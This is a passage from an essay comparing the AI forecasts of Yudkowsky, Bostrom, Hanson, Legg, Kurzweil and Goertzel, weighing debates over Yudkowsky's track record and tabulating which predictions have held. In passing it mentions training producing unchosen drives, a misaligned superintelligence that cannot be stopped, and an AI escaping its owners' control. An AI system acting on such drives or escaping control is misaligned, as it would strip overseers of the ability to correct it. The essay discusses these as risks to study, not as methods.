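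A conclusion can still hold when the reasons for it change. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a new reason for theirs: training produces strange drives that nobody chose. That reason has to be judged separately, and the old arguments about a seed AI with a goal written by programmers do not strengthen it.

### Yudkowsky's case for augmenting humans first

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. They suggest using the time to make some people much more intelligent, so that those people can work out how to build a superintelligence safely.

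One argument for enhancing humans is that they start with human motives, so nobody has to instill those motives through a training process they don't understand. Enhancement could also make researchers better at judging plans for building superintelligence. If a superintelligence with the wrong aims cannot be stopped, its builders must know beforehand that their plan will work. Yudkowsky thinks today's researchers are too easily persuaded by plans that would fail, and that people would need to be considerably more capable to judge such plans reliably.

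This is a large change from 1999, when he planned to build the seed AI himself by about 2010. He recommends augmentation but does not expect it to come first unless governments stop AI. The halt would probably have to last for decades, since selected embryos take that long to become researchers and nobody has shown that gene editing or any other method can greatly raise an adult's intelligence. Enhanced researchers might also use their ability to build AI sooner, so the plan depends on the halt continuing after they begin work.

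### Bostrom and Hanson

Bostrom has been more willing than Yudkowsky to revise his views in response to recent AI. In interviews around the publication of *Deep Utopia*, his 2024 book about life if the development of superintelligence goes well, he said he was surprised by how human-like AI systems were at this stage. *Superintelligence* had described a machine that might care only about counting grains of sand, but had said little about a period of years in which millions of people would talk to AIs that had picked up human habits.

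In a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence, Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because people now alive will die of ageing and disease without superintelligence. He suggests moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to slow down in the final stages, whereas Yudkowsky wants to stop much earlier.

Bostrom's advice suits scaled deep learning better than it would have suited a seed AI. A developer who trains ever larger models has natural points at which to pause and test them. A seed AI that improved itself from below human level to far above it in a few days would leave almost no time for that. But the advice depends on developers recognising the last safe point and being able to stop there despite competition.

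Hanson wrote several essays on AI risk in 2023. In one, he called AIs humanity's "mind children" and argued that people should let them choose their own values, as they let their human descendants do. He had once looked to emulations as successors with human minds. Language models are not copies of particular people, but they have a different link to humanity because they learn from human culture. He continued to argue against the idea of one AI suddenly escaping its owners' control.

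Hanson's forecast that emulations would come first has become much less likely, but his case for calm does not depend on it. That case requires AIs to inherit enough from people to count as descendants. Learning from human writing may not be enough, since an AI can know human values without sharing them.

### Legg, Kurzweil and Goertzel

Legg and Kurzweil have had less to revise. In an October 2023 interview, Legg stood by his forecast of about 2028, but he thought existing language models lacked a good equivalent of episodic memory, which lets people quickly learn and remember particular events. He also thought real creativity would require searching through possibilities, as AlphaGo had done. He thought researchers could probably solve both problems fairly soon.

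In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI. He also still expects people to merge with AI during the 2030s, using tiny devices that connect their brains to computers. Progress in language models makes the first forecast more plausible but does not support the second.

Goertzel thinks scaling is not enough, and he also rejects the conclusion of Yudkowsky's 2025 book. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, he recalls heading research at Yudkowsky's institute in the 2000s, where the two men tried to reconcile their views and mostly failed. He accuses Yudkowsky of swinging between the claim that only he could build safe AGI and the claim that anyone who builds AGI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky's early plans and recent book do differ about that much, but working on the problem for two decades without solving it gave him some reason to think it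 harder than he had before.

### Disbelief in neural networks, or a misjudged date?

Yudkowsky's defenders say that his old posts criticized bad reasons for believing in neural networks, and that he never denied the networks could work. They say his mistake was about timing, and that nearly everyone else made it too. In 2008 even enthusiasts had little more to show than programs that read handwritten digits. The defenders add that the path from those networks to modern ones was unclear, because researchers still had to find designs that trained well.

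Critics say Yudkowsky's old passages should be read together. They argue that someone who expected neural networks to succeed would have had little reason to say he was no fan of them, or to mock people outside AI for thinking they were the next big idea. One reader also remembers Yudkowsky writing in a Facebook group around 2015 that deep learning was not the royal road to AGI. Others have asked for the post, but nobody in the discussion produced it, so the memory is weak evidence.

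Eliezer Yudkowsky's later writing suggests that he was wrong about more than the date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined opponent asks whether he had foreseen by 2006 that gradient descent would be the method of choice, and he answers, "Ha! No." He also expects the GPT design to stop improving soon after GPT-3. Neural networks were already working in 2021, when he wrote this, so a mistake about the date alone would not explain that expectation. He seems to have doubted that large networks trained this way could reach AGI without important new ideas, though he did not deny that networks could be useful.

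Some defenders suggest that he might have seen the potential of neural networks and kept quiet to avoid speeding up AI. He does withhold ideas for this kind of reason. He told Ngo that he had specific ideas about how to reach AGI without simply adding layers, but that revealing a correct theory would do harm. However, a forecaster can keep a prediction secret and still prove it later by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that hides a text but can later show that it has not changed. Without a record like that, nobody can distinguish secret foresight from hindsight. This defense also fits poorly with the 2008 posts, since he could have kept the secret by avoiding the subject.

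Critics say Yudkowsky misreports Moravec's forecast. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imaginary Moravec who predicts human-level AI in about 2010. The critics point out that the relevant section of Moravec's 1988 book is headed "human equivalence in 40 years", which gives 2028. He expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power in 2010. His graph leaves some room for doubt, but if the critics are right, his first forecast for human-level AI has not failed, and Yudkowsky's leading example of a failed forecast from biology is wrong.

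### Garfinkel's list and Ngo's reply

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published a list of Yudkowsky's dramatic early claims. Yudkowsky had claimed, for example, that nanotechnology would probably destroy humanity within about a decade, that a small group around him might soon build AGI, and that AI would advance very suddenly, in one place, without needing much compute. Garfinkel concluded that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of others who had thought seriously about the subject.

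He later acknowledged that he had called his examples cherry-picked without explaining how he found them. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and then used the examples that came to mind first. A fuller search might have turned up more successes. He also thought he should have argued more for his conclusion or dropped it. But he still saw a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of it, because overconfidence can lead someone to accept an idea early.

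Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Counting mistakes favours people who say little, and originating important ideas matters more than attaching accurate probabilities to them. He illustrated this with an organisation whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and everyone else gives them 10%. If a donor halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence and then gives it 30% of the weight, the result is

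0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

This is about twice the 10% the donor would get by ignoring him. Ngo thought a twofold difference rarely changes a grant decision in such an uncertain field.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that the factor can be much larger. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should think that preventing an equally deadly pandemic matters in only one possible future out of 10,000. If they put the risk at 50% instead, it should matter in half of them, which makes the same work 5,000 times as valuable. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, but the example shows why a decision-maker may need accurate probabilities as well as good ideas.

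Ngo makes a good case for reading Yudkowsky closely on what a self-improving or opaque AI might do. Garfinkel's standard is more useful for judging Yudkowsky's views on the route AI would take. Yudkowsky helped persuade people to take superintelligence seriously, but this gave him no special knowledge of which method would lead to it.

### Telling a revision from a rescue

Anyone can explain a failed forecast afterwards, so a fair test of a revised view is whether it rules out any outcomes and whether its author stated it before the evidence came in.

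Yudkowsky applies much the same test to others in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He takes Cotra's assumptions to imply that algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, he argues, 50 times the compute should be enough to repeat any 2021 achievement with 2006 methods, which he thinks is plainly false. His imagined opponents reply that his own outlook would have led him in 1988 to expect AGI even earlier than 2010. He concedes that this criticism has some weight.

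| Claim | When stated | What would count against it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: opaque networks are hard to make safe | 2008 | A reliable way to check a network's aims | Still standing |
| Yudkowsky: a scaled-up GPT stops improving soon after GPT-3 | 2021 | Much stronger models of the same kind | Failed, and partly conceded in 2023 |
| Yudkowsky: mixture-of-experts probably leads nowhere | 2021 | Leading developers adopting it | Failed |
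| Yudkowsky: deep learning is the last method only if the end comes early | 2021 | Superintelligence from deep learning well after 2040 | Open |
| Yudkowsky: self-improvement was only ever about going beyond human level | 2021, about earlier texts | Earlier plans for a program that improves itself below human level | Partly a rescue |
| Legg: AGI probably between 2018 and 2036 | 2009 | No AGI by 2036 | Open |
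| Goertzel: no human-level AGI from a system centred on a language model | 2023 | Such a system reaching AGI | Open |

Mixture-of-experts divides a network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token, which saves compute. DeepSeek built R1-Zero on such a network. Yudkowsky had already hedged by writing that he would not draw attention to the technique if he thought it promising, so readers can learn very little from his forecast, whether it proves right or wrong.

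In 2021, Ngo expected AI to become better at science than people of low intelligence before it reached AGI. Yudkowsky suspected that AI trained by gradient descent "without-much-general-intelligence" would not get even that far. He said a future GPT might hold its own in a debate with an economics professor by repeating arguments it had read, and still be unable to do science. Ngo complained that this made their disagreement difficult to test.

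Networks trained by gradient descent have since proved new theorems. Yudkowsky's suspicion was wrong if these networks have little general intelligence. If they have a lot, his suspicion could still be right, but his doubt that such training would produce general intelligence looks mistaken. He could argue that reinforcement learning and the tools around the models supplied what the GPT design lacked. That would be a real revision if he also named something that this combination will not be able to do.
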